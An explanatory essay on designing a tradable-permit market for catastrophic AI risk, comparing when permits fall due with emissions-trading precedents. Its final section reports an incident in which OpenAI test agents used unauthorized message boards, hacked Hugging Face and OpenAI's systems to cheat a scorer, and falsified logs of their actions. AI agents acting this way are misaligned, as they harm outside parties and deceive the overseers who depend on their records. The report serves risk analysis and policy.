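# When permits fall due in a market for catastrophic AI risk: training runs, releases or model updates

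## Permits for catastrophe risk and the question of when they fall due

Cap-and-trade limits a harm that many firms cause together. A government sets the total harm it will accept, divides that total into permits, and lets firms trade them. Governments have used it mostly against air pollution. In principle, a regulator could apply it to the probability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes a catastrophe, requiring each developer to hold permits for the share of that probability it adds. The regulator would then have to decide which event uses up a permit. For a smokestack, the natural choice is the moment the smoke leaves it. An AI model has no single equivalent moment, because a company trains it, puts it to use, and keeps changing it afterwards.

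### How cap-and-trade works

The US Environmental Protection Agency runs several such markets, and its *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* describes their common features. The agency caps total emissions for a period and issues permits, usually called allowances in pollution law. In its Acid Rain Program, one allowance covers one ton of sulfur dioxide. Depending on the program, power plants get their allowances free or buy them at auction. A plant that expects to emit more than its allowances cover can install a scrubber, switch to a cleaner fuel, or buy allowances from a plant with a surplus. A plant with a surplus can sell the extra allowances or save ("bank") them for a later period.

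Trading allowances changes which plants cut emissions, but not the total emitted. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons and each hold 80 allowances. Cutting a ton costs the first plant $200 and the second $1,000. If each plant cuts 20 tons, the total cost is $24,000. If the first instead cuts 40 tons and sells its 20 spare allowances to the second for, say, $500 each, emissions are still 160 tons, but the cuts cost only $8,000 and both plants are better off.

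The firm then surrenders its permits, which means it hands them back and the regulator destroys them. Under the European Union's emissions trading directive (2024), the operator of a power station or factory must surrender, by 30 September each year, as many allowances as the tonnes it emitted in the previous calendar year. An operator that falls short pays a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, which rises with inflation, and still owes the missing allowances the next year. Having to make up the shortfall protects the cap, because with the fine alone any firm willing to pay €100 a tonne could emit as much as it liked.

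How the government first hands out permits mostly determines who pays. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the two common ways of giving them out for free. Grandfathering gives a firm permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions, while benchmarking bases the amount on the firm's current output and on how cleanly an efficient firm would produce it. Both methods need good records, and so does setting the cap. According to the European Commission, governments based the first European caps, for 2005 to 2007, on estimates because they had no reliable emissions data. They issued more allowances than firms needed, and the price fell to zero in 2007. They tightened the cap once they had verified data, and by 2023 emissions from European power and industry plants had fallen by about 47% from 2005 levels. The Commission says the market contributed to that fall.

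### A market in chances of catastrophe

A permit for catastrophe risk covers a probability instead of a ton of emissions. Each permit gives its holder the right to impose a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, much as decision analysts measure everyday dangers in one-in-a-million chances of death. If the regulator caps permits at 500 for a year, it accepts a one-in-2,000 chance of an AI catastrophe that year. Small probabilities roughly add, so if one developer imposes 40 chances in a million and another imposes 25, the total is about 65 in a million.

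Adding probabilities together stops working when they are large, and some published estimates are very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A 10% chance corresponds to 100,000 permits. Eighteen risks of 10% each add up to 180%, which is impossible as a probability; if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The survey counted as catastrophic anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent intangible harm. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which started at 800 million deaths, produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, or 100 to 3,500 permits. A regulator would therefore have to define a catastrophe before it could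 say how many permits anyone owes.

A deeper difference from pollution is that a chimney monitor measures tons already emitted, whereas the probability of a catastrophe has to be estimated. If the estimate is 40 in a million and a year passes without a catastrophe, that is almost no evidence about whether the right figure was 4 or 400. Other industries do use numerical risk limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. They also cite the British nuclear regulator's view that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, though, they judge risk estimates still highly unreliable and advise against basing decisions on them alone.

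No market in permits for catastrophic AI risk exists. The nearest idea in the literature on company safety practice is the risk "budget" in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A developer may use this budget to build different capabilities, up to a fixed tolerance, but the framework includes no trading between firms. The published proposals for tradable AI permits measure computing power, or the machines that supply it, rather than the probability of catastrophe. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the computing power used for high-stakes training runs. Larsen and colleagues, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), would sell permits to build computing hardware and robots. Bornstein and Bedi would limit the computing power used to serve users.

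*Risk Contracts*, an informal forum post, is the only earlier proposal that measures permits in probabilities. It describes freely tradable rights to risk destroying the world, starting from a personal budget of five chances in a trillion. Commenters objected that nobody could measure such a number. The author replied that an upper bound would be enough, because a builder could add safeguards until the bound fit the budget. The critics answered that the largest danger usually lies outside the model used to calculate the bound. This objection is strong, and it applies at one in a million as well as at five in a trillion. A permit market for catastrophe can only be as good as the risk estimates behind it, which is one reason it matters when in an AI model's life they are made.

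### Four choices inside the word "when"

To set when a permit falls due, a regulator must make four separate decisions: which event triggers the obligation, who owes the permits, where the quantity is measured, and by what date the permits must be surrendered.

The European carbon market's rules for shipping separate the trigger, the liable party, the measurement and the due date. Emitting greenhouse gas on a voyage triggers the obligation, although only half the emissions count when one port lies outside the EU. The shipping company owes the allowances even if a charterer bought the fuel and chose the route, but it can claim the cost back from the charterer. The company monitors its ships' emissions, and a verifier checks the results. The allowances are due on 30 September of the following year, nine months after the last of the emissions.

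For an AI model, the event that triggers the permit obligation might be public release. Either the developer or the cloud company whose machines run the model could owe the permits. A test laboratory might take the measurement weeks earlier, and the permits might fall due the day before release or at the end of the year. The regulator can change any one of these without changing the others. People most often confuse the triggering event with the measurement. Training is convenient to measure because data centers log computing power closely, but it doesn't have to be the trigger. A regulator can measure during training and collect the permits much later.

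Climate-policy writers have a term for part of this question. In *Scope of a Greenhouse Gas Cap-and-Trade Program*, the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), a US think tank, uses "point of regulation" for the choice of who must hold allowances at the end of each period. "Point of obligation" is slightly broader, covering both who must surrender permits and for what event.

### The life of a model

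A regulator choosing which event makes permits fall due needs to know what happens to a model and in what order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most of this sequence.

Developing a model begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images and other data until it has learned general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then adapts the model to its purpose, for example by training it further on selected data or by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Pre-training and post-training together make up the training run. Testing measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards (filters, monitoring, limits on access) hold up. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

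Next, the developer's own staff and software use the model internally, often before the public has heard of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that leading companies increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, so one model can help to build the next. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service that the developer runs or as open weights, a file of the model's parameters that anyone can download. Deployment covers both internal use and release.

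Updates come next and include more training, new tools, new instructions, connection to fresh data, and stronger or weaker safeguards. An update can change what a model can do without a new round of pre-training. Retirement is the last stage, when the developer stops running the model and secures or deletes its parameters. A developer can retire a model that it has kept on its own machines, but not one with open weights, because it does not control the copies.

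Of these events, the training run, deployment and the update are serious candidates for the charge. Koessler and colleagues give a reason to consider the first two, because they think the risk could stem largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

The following case shows how much the choice of when permits fall due matters. Suppose a developer trains a model, uses it inside the company for a year to write code and help design its successor, and never offers it to anyone else. Assessors estimate a 40 in a million chance that this use leads to a catastrophe.

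- With a charge on release alone, the developer owes nothing, and 40 chances in a million sit outside the cap.
- With a charge on deployment that includes internal use, it owes 40 permits on the day its staff start using the model.
- With a charge on training, it owes permits before the run begins. Nobody can test the model yet, so the assessors have to forecast both its abilities and its uses, and they might as easily arrive at 10 or 200.
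- With a charge on updates alone, it owes nothing until it changes something. If it later connects the model to the internet and the estimate rises to 65, it owes 25 permits for the change and none for the original 40.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how existing rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", which lets a company run a working system internally without any obligation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that other experts have also identified internal use as a potential loophole. Charging for permits only at release would widen this gap by giving companies a reason to keep their riskiest models internal, where outsiders can learn least about them.

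### Six tests for a point of obligation

C2ES weighs three criteria for deciding which polluters belong in a carbon market: broad coverage, measurable emissions and easy administration. A market in catastrophe risk needs more criteria, mainly because nobody can repair the harm.

1. It catches the risk. The permits that developers surrender should match the probability they impose, wherever in a model's life it arises. In the case above, a charge on release fails outright.

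2. Somebody can measure the quantity at that point. The advice in EPA's *Best Practices* is to check the ability to measure each source's emissions while designing the program, and Europe's first caps show the price of guessing. In AI the test pulls against the previous one. Koessler and colleagues call the computing power spent on training a "very imperfect proxy for risk", yet it is easy to measure and to forecast early. Risk itself is what the permits are about, and it is the hardest thing to measure. They add that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

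3. It rewards risk reduction. A power plant that fits a scrubber needs fewer allowances the same year. A developer that spends money on better safeguards should likewise owe fewer permits, which cannot happen if the debt depends only on the size of the model or on the number of models. A comment under the forum post *Secondary Risk Markets* makes the point about a cap of, say, three new AIs a year with companies bidding for the places: the places would go to whoever expects the most profit from success, and not to whoever seems least likely to fail.

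4. It falls on few and solvent parties. Regulators can audit a handful of large companies closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the number able to carry out the most advanced training runs at "only a few", each doing so once or twice a year. The number of people who can modify a downloadable model is far larger, and most of them could pay neither for many permits nor for a serious penalty.

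5. It comes before the harm. Europe can collect allowances nine months late because the factory is still there and still owes them. After a catastrophe the debtor may be bankrupt or gone, and so may the regulator. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme "judgment-proof problem", meaning that a party which cannot pay for the damage has little reason to fear the bill, and he proposes fees in advance, priced by risk. Permits have to follow the same rule and reach the regulator before the risky act.

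6. It is hard to avoid. A container ship bound for Europe could halve its bill for a long voyage's last leg, or cut it further, by stopping at a port just outside the EU, so the directive provides for a list of such ports: those less than 300 nautical miles away where more than 65% of the container traffic merely changes ships. AI developers would have their own nearby ports. They could split one training run into several, move a run to another country, label a working system as research, or describe a new model as an update to an old one.

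## Upstream and downstream obligations in emissions trading

Carbon-market designers have argued for decades about the point of obligation, because fuel passes through many firms before anybody burns it. A government can demand permits from the coal mine, the power plant that burns the coal, or the company that sells the electricity to households. The choice affects how much monitoring costs and which firms have a reason to change their behavior.

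The economist Erin Mansur's *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy* (2012) uses American gasoline to show how long a fuel's supply chain can be. Companies around the world pump the crude oil, and pipelines and tankers bring it to about 150 refineries in the United States. The gasoline then goes to about 390 large wholesale terminals, by truck to some 105,000 filling stations, and finally into 244 million vehicles. A little carbon dioxide escapes at every link, but the vast majority comes from the vehicles, the link with the most parties to charge.

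For gasoline, "upstream" usually means the refinery and "downstream" the vehicle. For electricity, they sometimes mean the power plant and the retailer, so the terms make sense only for a given supply chain.

### Three ways to cut emissions

Mansur's model starts from a firm that makes a single product. Its emissions are three numbers multiplied together:

emissions = q × F × r

Here q is the firm's output, F is the carbon in the fuel it burns per unit of output, and r is the fraction of that carbon it emits. A firm that faces no carbon charge has no reason to capture carbon, so its r is 1. The firm can cut emissions by producing less, burning a cleaner fuel, or capturing some of the carbon before it leaves the chimney.

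A regulator can charge for q × F × r, which takes a meter on the chimney or something equally good. Or it can charge for q × F, the carbon in the fuel, which takes only the fuel supplier's sales records. Either way the firm picks q, F and r to make the largest profit:

profit = sales − production cost − cost of cutting emissions − charge

A firm charged τ dollars per ton emitted captures carbon until capturing another ton would cost τ dollars. It adjusts q and F in the same way. Every firm therefore uses every method up to the same cost per ton, which minimizes the total cost of the cut. If the charge is instead t dollars per ton of carbon in the fuel, the bill doesn't depend on r. Capturing carbon then costs money and saves none, so the firm leaves r at 1. It still has a reason to produce less or buy cleaner fuel.

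Suppose a power plant produces 100 units of electricity from coal containing one ton of carbon per unit. It captures none of the carbon, so the share released, r, is 1 and the plant emits 100 × 1 × 1 = 100 tons. The government requires it to cut emissions to 40 tons. The plant could install a scrubber that captures 60% of the carbon, at $10 a ton, reducing r to 0.4. Or it could switch to a fuel with 0.4 tons of carbon per unit, at $30 a ton. If the regulator counts tons at the chimney, the plant installs the scrubber for 60 × $10 = $600. If the regulator counts tons in the fuel, the scrubber doesn't help, so the plant switches fuel for 60 × $30 = $1,800. Emissions fall to 40 tons in both cases, but counting carbon in the fuel costs the plant $1,200 more.

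The two rules can also lead the plant to make different cuts. Suppose it has no fixed target and can buy permits at $20 a ton. If the rule counts emissions at the chimney, the plant cuts all 60 tons, because cutting a ton costs only $10. If the rule counts fuel, switching fuels costs more than buying permits, so the plant buys 100 permits and emits 100 tons as before. Under a cap, another firm then has to make the cut, probably at greater expense.

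In practice, costs rise as firms use up their cheapest options, so firms in Mansur's model combine methods. Suppose the first ton of fuel switching costs $1, the second $2 and so on, and scrubbing costs half as much at each step. The cheapest way to cut 60 tons is to scrub 40 and switch fuel for 20, because the last ton then costs $20 by either method. This costs about $600 in total, compared with about $1,800 for fuel switching alone. Mansur calls the difference "AddCost", the additional cost of charging for the input. He expects it to grow as the point of obligation moves further from the chimney, since each step away usually means that fewer ways of cutting emissions reduce what a firm owes. The loss may also grow over time, because nobody has a reason to invent a better scrubber if scrubbing earns nothing.

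In a comment published with Mansur's chapter, Roberton Williams adds that a firm may cut its use of the charged input without cutting pollution, by switching to an input that pollutes just as much but carries no charge.

### The cost of watching many parties

If only the cost of cutting emissions mattered, the regulator would always charge at the chimney. But monitoring also costs money, and Mansur makes the simple assumption that it costs κ dollars per party, whether polluter or fuel supplier. With n polluters and m suppliers, charging at the chimney adds n × κ to the cost, and charging for fuel adds m × κ plus AddCost. The regulator picks whichever adds less.

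If a thousand of the made-up plants are in one market, all buying from ten fuel suppliers, and monitoring costs $500 a party, charging at the chimney costs $600,000 for the cuts and $500,000 for monitoring, or $1.1 million in total. Charging for fuel costs $1.8 million for the cuts and $5,000 for monitoring, so charging at the chimney is cheaper. If monitoring costs $2,000 a party, charging for fuel is cheaper, at $1.82 million compared with $2.6 million. The two designs cost the same when monitoring costs about $1,200 a party.

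Monitoring refineries would cost far less than monitoring cars. Monitoring 244 million vehicles at $100 each would cost $24.4 billion, while monitoring 150 refineries would cost $150 million even at $1 million each. Charging refineries gives up almost no opportunities to cut emissions, because drivers can hardly capture carbon dioxide at the tailpipe. The higher price of gasoline still gives them a reason to drive less or buy a smaller car.

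Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) extended this count to the whole US economy in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*. They found that the government could cover 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions by collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points, all upstream in the fuel supply chain. They judged that adding some other sources could raise coverage to nearly 90% at a modest extra cost. They were designing a tax, but they expected a permit market to use the same collection points.

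Moving upstream does not always mean fewer parties. Mansur notes that more firms extract oil worldwide than own American refineries. In coal the two ends of the chain nearly tie: Metcalf and Weisbach counted 1,438 mines and 1,470 coal-burning generating units. They preferred the mines, partly because mines also release methane and could pay for that at the same time. For natural gas, C2ES compared five places to put the obligation:

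| Who owes the permits | Companies | Share of the CO2 from natural gas that they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Producers and importers | 825 | 94% |
| Processors and importers | 572 | 70% |
| Pipelines | 132 | 87% |
| Large users | 5,382 | 55% |
| Large users and local distributors | 5,532 | 97% |

Pipelines, in the middle of the chain, are the fewest, yet regulating them would cover more of the carbon than regulating the processors upstream. Covering the last few percent would mean regulating about forty times as many companies. The best place to regulate can also change as technology makes monitoring cheaper. Mansur thinks that regulating 250 million vehicles individually may become feasible some day.

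### Sales that escape the charge

A charge on emissions raises the price of what the charged firms sell, and firms outside the system respond by selling more. Economists use the term "leakage" for the resulting emissions. Mansur values the damage from leakage as the carbon price times the leaked emissions. If a charge of $20 a ton leads foreign factories to make 200 more units, each emitting a ton, the leakage does $4,000 of harm that the market's figures omit.

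How much a charge leaks depends on which link of the supply chain it falls on. Mansur advises charging, other things being equal, where outside suppliers have the most trouble expanding. When he wrote, the United States pumped a third of the oil it used. A charge on American wells alone would have missed the other two-thirds, and refiners could have replaced domestic crude with imports. A charge at the refinery would have missed gasoline imported already refined, about 12% of consumption. A charge on a narrow category of goods tends to leak more than one on a broad category, because buyers find close substitutes more easily.

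Governments can try to reduce leakage by charging imports too. This is fairly simple for fuels, since the carbon is in the fuel when it arrives. Metcalf and Weisbach point out that for manufactured goods, the customs office would need to know how the foreign factory made each item and what energy it used. They suggest charging imports an average rate and letting a firm prove that its own is lower.

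### Paying for cuts further down the chain

A regulator that charges upstream can try to restore the incentive to cut emissions downstream by rewarding those cuts. The fuel supplier pays for all the carbon in the coal, and a power plant that captures some of it receives credits, known as offsets, that other firms can use in place of permits. An AI regulator could similarly give refunds for safeguards that a developer adds after training.

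To count the tons a plant has cut for an offset, the regulator has to guess how much the plant would have emitted otherwise, which only the plant knows. Metering emissions at the chimney doesn't require this guess. A bad guess can make things worse than having no offsets.

Suppose a plant would have emitted 100 tons, but the regulator estimates 140, and permits cost $20 a ton. The plant installs a $1,000 scrubber that cuts its emissions by 30 tons, to 70. The regulator measures the cut from 140 and grants 70 credits, worth $1,400. The plant makes $400, although the scrubber prevents only $600 of harm. Other firms use the credits to emit 70 more tons, so total emissions rise by 40 tons. Those firms save $1,400 by not cutting, but the scrubber costs $1,000 and the additional 40 tons do $800 of damage, which leaves society $400 worse off than if the regulator had never offered the credits.

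A guess that is too low does less harm. If the regulator guesses 80 tons for the same plant, a scrubber that catches 30 tons earns only 10 credits, worth $200. If the scrubber costs $400, the plant will not build it, although it would prevent $600 of harm. But the plant would not have built it without offsets either.

Baseline estimates that are right on average do not solve the problem, because plants choose whether to join. Plants whose baselines are too high sign up and those whose baselines are too low stay out, so the credits go disproportionately to cuts that did not happen. Mansur draws here on Juan-Pablo Montero's 1999 study of voluntary participation in the US Acid Rain Program, which described this self-selection.

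Mansur's final formula adds the four terms for each link in the chain: the additional cost of cutting emissions, the number of parties times the cost of monitoring one, the damage from leakage, and the net loss from offsets, which can be negative if the offsets work well. The regulator should put the obligation at the link with the smallest sum. In most industries nobody has good figures for all four terms, so regulators have mostly relied on rough counts, existing records and politics.

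### Sulfur at the smokestack

When the US Congress created the market in sulfur dioxide permits in 1990, it put the obligation on the power plants and required them to install meters that continuously record what goes up the stack. Coal varies a lot in sulfur content, and a scrubber can remove more than 90% of the sulfur dioxide after the coal is burned. The sulfur in a shipment of coal is therefore a poor guide to how much will reach the air unless one also knows which plant will burn it.

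Mansur argues that charging for the sulfur in coal would have given plants a reason to buy low-sulfur coal but none to install scrubbers. He infers from the number of scrubbers plants installed that such a charge might have been quite costly. The inference is reasonable, though the charge would still have encouraged plants to switch to low-sulfur coal, which cheaper rail freight from the western states had made attractive. Plants made a large part of their early cuts this way. Congress had little to gain from moving the obligation upstream, since there were only a few thousand large chimneys and every plant could afford meters.

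Congress took the upstream route for ozone-depleting gases. C2ES explains that the United States complied with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on those gases, by using tradable allowances for their production, which it eventually ended. There were far too many refrigerators and spray cans to monitor, but only a few factories. Most of the gas a factory made would eventually leak out, whoever bought it.

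### Europe's two systems

When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, it placed the obligation on the installation, meaning the individual power station or factory. The original system now covers around 45% of the bloc's greenhouse gas emissions, including flights and shipping, according to Ireland's Climate Secretariat in *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026). It was initially restricted to carbon dioxide, and C2ES says this was partly because governments could estimate emissions from fuel records they already had. Most installations still calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn instead of measuring them at the chimney, so much of the measuring happens at the fuel delivery even though the obligation falls on the plant.

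If the fuel data were good enough, Europe could have charged fuel suppliers from the start. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest that politics may explain why it didn't. Drivers already paid high taxes on motor fuel, and governments wanted to leave out road transport, which is hard to do when the charge falls on refineries that also serve other customers. Metcalf and Weisbach also suspect that free permits for big industrial firms helped buy off companies that might have blocked the law.

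Europe is adding road transport and buildings through a second market, usually called ETS2. The European Commission's *About the ETS2* describes it as an upstream system, in which fuel suppliers, rather than households and drivers, monitor and report emissions. In Ireland, the Climate Secretariat says, the suppliers are generally the companies already registered for the taxes on mineral oil, natural gas and solid fuel, so the government has a list of them and years of data on their sales. Suppliers have had to monitor and report since January 2025, before anyone has to pay. Collecting data first avoids the mistake of 2005, when governments based the first caps on estimates.

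The two systems cover fuel from the same pipelines and refineries, so the industry could pay for the same carbon twice, a problem Mansur describes as chains that cross. This happens if a refinery pays for the carbon in its fuel oil and then sells the oil to a power plant that pays for its emissions. European suppliers therefore have to establish who will use the fuel, and they owe permits only for fuel that goes to the sectors in the second system. C2ES describes a similar split as one option for American natural gas, with distributors covering the gas that goes to homes and large users covering their own.

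ETS2 was to start in 2027, but ICAP, an international forum of governments that run carbon markets, reports that the start has moved to 1 January 2028. The change came in the same package as Regulation (EU) 2026/667 (2026), which amends the European climate law to set the bloc's climate target for 2040. Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) reports that member states feared steep rises in energy prices, which would hit poor households hardest, and that the Iran war has revived those fears. Germany wants to keep to 2028, but the leaders of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic asked in late November 2026 for a delay to 2030, according to Euronews' *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030* (2026). The legal date is still 2028. Putting the obligation on suppliers spares drivers the paperwork, but suppliers are expected to pass the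 cost on, and voters still object to the price at the pump.

### New Zealand's fuel importers and farmers

New Zealand's emissions trading scheme has placed energy obligations upstream from the start. Companies that import or refine petrol and diesel, mine coal, or produce natural gas must surrender a unit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that their fuel will release. The country has only a handful of fuel companies. Its one refinery closed in 2022, so all its petrol and diesel is now imported, and the government can check fuel importers' returns against import records.

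Under the scheme, a methanol manufacturer can claim units for the carbon from natural gas that it locks into its product instead of emitting. Some large fuel buyers, such as airlines, can volunteer to take over the obligation from their suppliers, which makes sense if they want to manage their own permits.

Farming was harder to cover. Cattle and sheep produce about half of New Zealand's greenhouse gases, and the government planned to charge meat and dairy processors because they are far fewer than farms. A processor knows how many litres of milk it has bought but not how much methane the cows produced. It would have paid an average rate per litre, so a farmer who cut the methane from each cow would have saved nothing. Surrender obligations for farming never took effect, and in 2024 Parliament took agriculture out of the scheme. Politics and worries about competitiveness were major reasons,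 but the weak link between litres of milk and tonnes of methane also made any charge on processors hard to defend as fair. C2ES lists manure and farm soils among the sources that are very difficult to measure, partly because emissions from the same activity vary so much between farms.

### Clean power on paper in California

California buys a large share of its electricity from other states, and some of that power used to come from coal plants. Requiring permits only from power plants inside the state would have missed those emissions and encouraged companies to import more. The state's utility regulators at first leaned towards putting the obligation on retailers, which buy power for homes and businesses. Each retailer would have had to add up the emissions from all the power it bought, wherever the plants stood, and hold permits for the total.

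Retailers don't produce emissions, so they would have had to trace each purchase back to a power plant. On a shared grid they could do this only through contracts, because no one can tell which plant's electricity reaches a particular house. Suppose a company in a neighboring state owns a hydroelectric dam and a coal plant that each generate 100 megawatt-hours, and the coal plant emits 100 tons. The company sells half of each plant's output to California, so 50 tons appear in California's accounts. Once the charge takes effect, the company assigns all the hydropower to California and all the coal power to its customers at home. California's accounts then show zero tons, but both plants run as before and total emissions are still 100 tons.

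Mansur calls this reshuffling and describes it as closer to an accounting exercise than to ordinary leakage, in which factories move or change their output. It can happen with any good whose origin is hard to trace and whose producers vary in how clean they are. If the United States taxed imports by their carbon content, even if it measured that content perfectly, foreign firms would tend to send their clean goods to America and sell the dirty ones elsewhere.

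*Upstream vs. Downstream CO2 Trading*, a comparison of the designs for electricity, concludes that the supposed benefits of charging retailers are speculative and do not justify the additional complexity. Supporters had argued that it would solve leakage, cost consumers less and encourage more energy saving. But consumers who save energy avoid the same cost under either design, so charging retailers gives them no further incentive. Once the system covers all producers and consumers, it works like a charge on power plants combined with a particular way of handing out the permits. In the meantime it complicates the short-term power market, where buyers normally purchase from a common pool without knowing which plant their electricity came from. Two variants avoid this problem by trading the emissions record separately from the power. Both amount to giving permits to generators for free and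 making consumers pay, either through a subsidy to generation or by buying back surplus permits.

California places the obligation on the "first deliverer" of electricity to the state's grid, which is the generator for power made in California and the importer for imported power. This keeps the number of parties small and puts most of the obligation on firms that control a power plant or have a contract with one. Imports still leave room for reshuffling. The state's rules forbid it and assign power of unknown origin a default emissions rate of about 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour, roughly that of a gas-fired plant. The default rate only partly helps against an importer that hides a coal plant, since coal emits about twice as much. It does not stop an importer from reshuffling by buying from a hydroelectric dam and reporting that truthfully.

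### The American dispute over ethanol credits

Americans have also long argued over the point of obligation in the Renewable Fuel Standard, a scheme created by Congress in 2005 that measures gallons of renewable fuel. Refiners and importers of gasoline and diesel must ensure that a certain amount of renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, goes into the national supply. Each gallon of ethanol comes with a credit, which the company that blends the ethanol into gasoline can detach and sell. Refiners submit credits to the EPA to prove that they have met their share.

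The refiner owes the credits, but the blending often happens later, at the wholesale terminal. Big oil companies own both refineries and terminals, so they earn most of their credits themselves. Merchant refiners sell their gasoline before anyone blends it and have to buy credits from others. When the price of a credit jumped from a few cents to more than a dollar in 2013, the merchants' costs rose too. Several of them, including Valero and CVR Energy, asked the EPA to move the obligation to whoever owns the fuel at the terminal, arguing that those companies were the ones able to blend more ethanol.

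In 2017 the EPA refused to move the obligation, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 2019. The agency reasoned that refiners recover the cost of the credits through the price of their gasoline, and that blenders already have an incentive to blend because they can sell the credits they earn. Moving the obligation would have brought in many more companies, some of them small, without increasing the use of ethanol. This reasoning follows Metcalf and Weisbach's general principle that who bears a tax does not depend on who sends in the payment. On this view, a regulator can choose the liable party purely for convenience.

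Merchant refiners never accepted that. Philadelphia Energy Solutions, which ran the largest refinery on the East Coast, blamed the credits when it filed for bankruptcy in 2018, while others pointed to its debts and the loss of cheap crude it had received by rail. Even a refiner that eventually recovers its costs needs the cash for credits on the due date. The principle also depends on prices adjusting freely. C2ES warns that when suppliers cannot pass on the full cost, firms further down the chain have less reason to cut emissions. Mansur describes a related problem in electricity, as do Metcalf and Weisbach: regulators may be more willing to let a utility raise its prices to cover higher fuel costs than to reflect the value of permits it received for free.

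### Why a charge on fuel works for carbon

Where regulators have successfully charged for pollution upstream, the quantity they measured determined how much pollution would follow. For fossil fuels, Metcalf and Weisbach describe "an almost perfect correspondence between input and output". A gallon of gasoline releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whether it is burned in a truck or a lawnmower, this year or next, so a regulator can measure fuel at the refinery and know, to within a small error, how much carbon dioxide will come out of millions of tailpipes.

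In Mansur's formula, the correspondence means that r stays at 1. He shows that when r cannot change, prices and output are the same whether the charge falls upstream or downstream. He proves this for a monopolist that sells to another monopolist, where one might expect each firm to mark up the charge in turn. Chiu, Mansley and Morgan (1998) had already found the same result when studying where along the supply chain a government should fight illegal drugs.

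Regulators can list the exceptions for carbon. Some oil ends up in asphalt, some natural gas in methanol or plastics, and a few plants capture their carbon and bury it. In each case r is below 1, and the regulator issues credits for the difference. These exceptions are manageable because they are few and inspectors can measure the quantities involved, such as the weight of the asphalt. C2ES adds that a proxy works best when it is something people buy and sell, because the buyer and the seller each have their own reason to record the quantity correctly.

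Fuel is also convenient to regulate upstream because no one can add fossil carbon to a gallon of gasoline after it leaves the refinery. Drivers can waste the gasoline or leave it in the tank, but they cannot make it emit more than the amount calculated from the refinery's records.

A regulator charging for catastrophic AI risk at the training run would need a similar quantity, one that it can measure during training and that largely determines the resulting risk. Computing power is the obvious candidate. How far the comparison with fuel holds depends on how much safeguards added after training can lower the risk, and on whether later updates to the model can raise it. If safeguards can lower the risk a lot, a charge on training would resemble a charge on the sulfur in coal, and developers would have no more reason to add safeguards than power plants would have had to install scrubbers. If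 updates can raise the risk, r could be greater than 1, and permits collected at the training run would cover too little of the risk. Both depend on when in a model's life the danger arises.

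## Finding the stages at which catastrophic risk is incurred

An AI model could contribute to a catastrophe in two broad ways, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person with bad intentions and access to the model uses it to do harm, for example to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. In loss of control, the model acts against its developer's intentions and nobody manages to stop it. This requires only a capable model that can affect the outside world, and developers often give models that ability long before release.

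### Training and testing

Pre-training carries little risk of its own, because the model only learns to predict text, images and other data, without using tools or taking actions. That changes in post-training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for succeeding at tasks, often with tools for running code or searching the web. Testing involves tools too, and testers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out everything a model can do. The model may also be less safe than the version customers eventually get because, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

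In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several models could exploit security flaws in software, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for a way to cheat. Their recorded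 reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment.

The agents were working with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, as the company explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. In a short summary with the same title as the METR report, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, names an internal model as the main one involved. He also passes on OpenAI's account that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the attack.

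Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents mostly aimed to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt says they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a regulator estimating the risk of a test would probably rely on the same kind of record.

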